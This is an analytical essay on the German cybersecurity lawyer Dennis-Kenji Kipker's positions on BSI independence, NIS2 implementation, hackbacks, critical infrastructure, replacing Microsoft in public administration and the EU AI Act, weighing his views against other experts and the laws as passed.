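The governing coalition had promised to restructure Germany's cybersecurity authorities and make the BSI more independent, and the committee asked its experts how to do it. In his written answer, Kipker first objected that the government used the term "cybersecurity" too broadly. Its 2021 strategy and 2022 agenda applied the term to digital sovereignty and the fight against online hate crime and child abuse images. He considered these legitimate aims, but thought they belonged under other laws and, where necessary, other authorities.

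The label "cybersecurity" can hide the conflict over software flaws inside the interior ministry, which oversees both the BSI and ZITiS, an office that develops investigative tools for the security authorities. Kipker accepted that the state will sometimes keep a flaw secret and asked only that nobody present this as a cybersecurity measure. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed such secrecy in 2021, on condition that the authority weighs the interests in each case.

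Kipker recommended that the government first reduce the BSI's tasks to cybersecurity in the narrow sense. The BSI Act still required the agency to support the police and intelligence services. The government should then make the BSI a supreme federal authority, outside any ministry. He considered two milder options, limiting the ministry to checking the legality of the BSI's decisions or moving the agency to the digital ministry, but thought neither would do enough for transparency. Companies and local councils have to tell the BSI about their weaknesses, and they will do so more readily if they can see how it reaches its decisions. He conceded that the proposal needed further study.

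The dispute came up again on 4 November 2024, at a hearing on the bill to implement NIS2. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 90. Sitzung* (2024) lists Kipker among the experts, along with the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, and Andreas Könen of the Brandenburg Institute for Society and Security. In an opinion for the Bundestag, Plattner also asked for a more independent BSI, to ease the conflict between public security and information security inside the ministry. Könen told the Bundestag that stating the BSI's scientific independence more clearly could help, but that it was wrong to free the BSI from supervision just when NIS2 was giving it new powers over companies.

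Könen's objection is serious, because an agency that can give orders needs someone to control it, but that need not be a ministry. Germany's federal data protection commissioner issues binding orders without a ministry above it and answers to parliament and the courts. Kipker and a co-author, Mayr, had also published a graduated set of legal options in 2023, so there were more choices than the existing arrangement and full independence.

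Parliament took a small step towards independence for the BSI. Bitkom (2025), the digital industry's association, wrote that an earlier version of the bill gave the BSI more professional independence but left it under the interior ministry. The act that parliament passed in November 2025 has the same basic arrangement.

Kipker also wanted the BSI to judge technical questions about untrustworthy suppliers and the interior ministry to judge security policy. His example was the BSI's 2022 warning against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker. The agency used its power to warn of security flaws, but mixed technical reasons with geopolitical ones. Kipker thought the power to prohibit critical components would have been the correct legal basis. He added that the BSI's reasoning would equally allow warnings against Chinese, American, Israeli and perhaps Indian products.

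But antivirus software has deep access to a computer and updates itself constantly. A hostile government could force the maker to send out a harmful update, and no test of the current code can rule that out. The higher administrative court in Münster upheld the warning in interim proceedings in April 2022, partly because of that access. Kipker responds that such a risk calls for a political judgement, which a ministry should make openly. He argued that if politics can override technical findings at will, nobody can predict what the state will do, and trust in the BSI suffers.

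The 2025 act includes little of what Kipker wanted. The interior ministry can now decide which components are critical, after consulting other ministries, and prohibit their use. Bitkom wanted the BSI and the Federal Network Agency to keep the main role in defining critical components, which is closer to Kipker's position.

Kipker saw no need for a law on "hackbacks", meaning counter-attacks on an attacker's computers. In 2019, Bavarian public radio disclosed parts of a government concept paper that set out four levels of response. The first two, blocking and diverting harmful traffic, are ordinary defence, and existing law covers them. At the upper two, German authorities would enter foreign networks to change or delete data, or shut systems down. The paper assigned these operations to the foreign intelligence service and the police. Kipker argued that only the armed forces could carry them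 out, and only in response to an armed attack from abroad.

That leaves Germany unable to strike back against most real cyberattacks, which fall below the threshold. Critics had been making this point since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kipker replied that the war had not removed the old problems: it is hard to prove who is behind an attack, the target may retaliate, and the state has to stockpile security flaws to strike back.

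Kipker's position on protecting critical infrastructure has changed. In 2023, when the government was planning an umbrella law (KRITIS-Dachgesetz) on physical protection, he wrote that physical protection and IT security had little in common legally, that many sector laws already dealt with physical protection, and that the new law should only fill gaps. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557*, Kipker (2025) criticised the eventual bill for failing to join physical protection and IT security. He warned of duplicate reporting and conflicting terms, and objected that the bill left out most of the public administration.

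He now pointed to sabotage of electrical substations and railways, and to spying by drone. In 2023 he had asked the government to prove that the threat had changed significantly, so new events could justify a change in his view. His two accounts of the existing law are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he described numerous sector rules, but in 2025 he wrote that physical infrastructure had no protection rules of its own.

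### NIS2's list of measures

Kipker has criticised NIS2 but also supports it. In the interview *Wie steht es um die Cyber-Resilienz?* (Compliance, 2025), he called the digital supply chain the most urgent danger in IT security. He said companies increasingly depend on cloud services, partly because of AI, and give little thought to what happens when one fails. He argued that a company can reduce these weaknesses by building NIS2 properly into its organisation, and that the directive gives thousands of firms a first reason to look at the subject. He did not expect it to produce widespread security by itself.

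Article 21 lists the minimum measures a company must take. Kipker called the list "more or less arbitrary" and said it created more uncertainty than clarity. The ten items are certainly of different kinds. Risk analysis is a process that should come first, staff training is a continuing task, and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs, for example, a password and a code from a phone) is a particular technique.

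Kipker (2024), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie*, explained that because the German bill copied the list almost word for word, companies could not tell exactly what they had to do or whether a measure suited their operations. For instance, a factory with old machine controls may have nowhere to install a modern login. He feared that companies would buy products to match the items on the list. In his view, management should first assess the company's own risks and then choose measures to fit them.

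But the law already contains much of what he asks for. In its bill of August 2025, Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung (2025), adopted the EU list and varied the strictness of the measures by category of company to keep them proportionate. The 2024 bill that Kipker examined also tied measures to a company's exposure to risk and to the social and economic effects of a failure. He cites that clause elsewhere in the same opinion as a reason to drop the separate category of "critical facilities". Germany also could not delete items from the list, because the directive sets a minimum.

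He was right that firms would still be unsure. His remedy is less clear, because he asks for more precision in the 2024 opinion and more openness to different technologies in the interview. These are hard to reconcile, since a precise list goes out of date quickly while an open one leaves small companies unsure what is required. His earlier work on the IT-Security Navigator suggests a compromise, in which the statute sets the goal and technical standards supply the detail.

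The opinion also raised narrower problems that were easier to fix. The bill made "immaterial damage" one of the tests for a significant incident without defining the term, so companies might report too much. It also used several overlapping terms for IT security and left unclear whether a head of department could count as "management" and so be personally responsible.

Germany missed the EU's October 2024 deadline by more than a year. According to the vendor Compliance Kit, the Bundestag passed the implementing act on 13 November 2025, and it has been in force since 6 December 2025. It applies to about 29,500 companies, which must register with the BSI. They must report a significant incident within 24 hours, add details within 72 hours and send a final report after a month. The list of ten categories of measures that Kipker criticised is now binding German law under section 30 of the revised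 BSI Act.

### Moving away from Microsoft

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to run and control its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers it cannot replace. Plattner had said that Germany could not achieve this for the time being because it depended too heavily on foreign hardware and software. In August 2025 the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, responded with an open letter. Kipker joined the argument the next month with the article "Abkehr von Microsoft" ("Moving away from Microsoft") in CyberSecurityQuarterly (2025).

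He wrote that both sides had missed their shared interest in ending the power of technology monopolies to blackmail their customers. Microsoft's operating system and office programs dominate German workplaces. The company then draws the same customers into its cloud, and increasingly into its AI services, until leaving becomes very difficult. Customers see little of the technology below the user interface, have hardly any say in how it develops and cannot bargain effectively over the price.

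In 2025 attackers exploited a critical flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, and German organisations were the worst affected in Europe. Kipker took this as further proof that Microsoft was not trustworthy. The incident supports him only in part. It shows the danger of so many offices using the same product, but competing products have flaws too, and he doesn't compare their records with Microsoft's.

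He proposed a planned withdrawal led by the federal government, whose purchasing power would influence the states and help create a market for alternatives. Public bodies could then spread their work across several clouds, so that the failure of one would not stop everything. He pointed to Schleswig-Holstein, which is replacing Microsoft's office programs, to Denmark's digital ministry, and to the "Deutschland-Stack", a shared IT platform for public administration that the federal government wants to complete by 2028.

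In slides from a lecture on 8 September 2025, *Datensicherheit und Datenschutz im transatlantischen Verhältnis*, Kipker (2025) described Donald Trump's second term as an "accelerant" for Europe's lack of digital sovereignty and predicted that the United States would become an ever less reliable partner in digital matters. He concluded that Europe needed control over its cloud services first. The slides are almost entirely headings and pictures, so the reasoning has to come from the article, which deals mainly with market power.

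The article lists better cybersecurity among the benefits of breaking up monopolies. This is in some tension with Kipker's 2023 statement to the Bundestag that digital sovereignty was a separate subject from cybersecurity. The two positions are compatible as long as he treats the choice of supplier as a political decision about public money, which the government may make without declaring an American product a security flaw.

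Kipker's argument is weakest on cost. He admits that the change would be neither easy nor free, but says that Germany would gain more than it could lose. He gives no figures for new licences, data transfer, retraining or the staff needed to run several clouds. A multi-cloud system also protects against failure only if an office can move its work between providers, which takes preparation and money. The article's byline lists his posts at the CII and as a professor and government adviser, but not his seat on Myra Security's advisory board.

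Plattner has since published her own proposals, with Köhler-Geib and Sinemus, in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, a paper the Bundesbank released in July 2026. They note that Europe imported 80% of its IT infrastructure and technologies in 2025 and, like Kipker, object that concentrated markets let providers set prices and keep out competitors. They are much more specific about feasibility, and they score each measure from 1 to 5.

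| Measure | Feasibility (5 = easy) | Impact (5 = high) |
|---|---|---|
| Better energy supply for data centres | 4 | 5 |
| EU-wide framework contract with European cloud providers | 3 | 5 |
| EU-wide framework contract with US cloud providers | 3 | 4 |
| Secure legal basis for buying European cloud services | 3 | 5 |
| Power to make sovereign providers compulsory in some cases, e.g. for critical infrastructure | 4 | 3 |
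| Negotiated guarantees for chip supplies | 2 | 3 |

Köhler-Geib and colleagues differ most clearly from Kipker in the third row. They would strengthen European providers and keep buying from the largest American ones, on common terms and with security requirements, whereas Kipker wants Microsoft out of public administration. Köhler-Geib and colleagues also rule out a fully independent chip supply for any government in the medium or long term, so Plattner's 2025 caution about hardware still applies.

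The scores are estimates, and the paper covers only some of the costs. Bringing photonic chips, which process information with light, into mass production would cost €2–4 billion, and research on other future chips would cost €50–100 million. Köhler-Geib and colleagues do not estimate the cost of replacing Microsoft in public offices. Without that figure, their mixed approach is the safer plan, because it improves the state's bargaining position before anyone has to switch.

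### The AI Act and company data

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Kipker discussed it in *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker explains why European AI regulation falls short*, an interview with The Paypers connected with a December 2024 conference. He mostly praises the act, despite the headline. He says it is the first law anywhere to deal with the safety and security of AI as a whole, and sees it as part of a European strategy to set an example for other countries.

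Kipker advises banks to train their own models on their own high-quality data, because a general language model may absorb bias from poor web data and nobody can fully explain its decisions. But a bank that collected data to perform a contract cannot simply reuse it for training. He says the AI Act does not directly address this data protection problem.

This is correct, but the EU deliberately split the rules between two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already governs the reuse of personal data, and the AI Act expressly leaves it in force. The AI Act adds requirements for the quality of training data in high-risk systems, including checks for bias. A bank therefore has to comply with both laws, and Kipker's warning is more useful as practical advice than as a criticism of the act. His advice to train in-house is realistic for a credit-scoring model, but few banks could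 build a language model as good as the commercial ones.

He also describes the act as stricter than it is. He names fraud detection and algorithmic trading as areas where banks often use high-risk AI. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but it exempts the detection of financial fraud and does not include trading. Kipker also says that a human must always make the final decision on closing an account or granting credit. The AI Act requires that people be able to supervise and override a high-risk system. The rule closest to his description is in the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, with some exceptions.

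In *Nationale und europäische Regulierung von KI durch den AI Act*, the lawyer Hans Steege (2025) points out a different gap. The act gives the citizens it is meant to protect no claim to damages, so someone harmed by a faulty system must rely on other laws. For that person, this omission is more serious than the one Kipker names, since the GDPR does provide for compensation, though only where someone has broken data protection rules.

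Companies often have the opposite complaint. The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews, reports particular difficulties where the AI Act overlaps with rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Smaller firms struggle to work out which rules apply to them. Writing data protection into the act as well could make this worse. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, other critics say the act hampers innovation, is unclear in places and does not suit newer technology such as language models.

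The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under the original timetable, which Steege sets out, the first provisions, including the prohibitions, applied from 2 February 2025. Rules for authorities and for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most remaining rules, including those for credit scoring, were due on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank should therefore take its deadline from the current text of the regulation, not the 2024 version.

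Germany was late here too. It had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but the coalition had collapsed in late 2024. A ministry draft of September 2025 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, and a government bill reached the Bundestag in March 2026, as Kilian (2026) notes in an opinion on the bill.

Kipker has also warned that people trust AI too much, both when entering data and when relying on its output. He made this point to the news site TechNadu in May 2025. In the interview, Pandagle's *Are Employees Thinking Before Sending Sensitive Company Data to LLMs?* (2025), he said he had often seen employees enter business secrets into language models, unaware that another user might later receive them. He wants companies to train their staff and enforce clear rules. He told The Paypers that fewer than half of German institutions had an AI policy, but did not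 name the survey.

The leak he describes can happen if a provider trains its models on customers' conversations, but many business contracts exclude such training. Even under those contracts, the information leaves the company and the provider may store it. German law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets employees paste designs into any chatbot they like could lose that protection even if no other user sees them.
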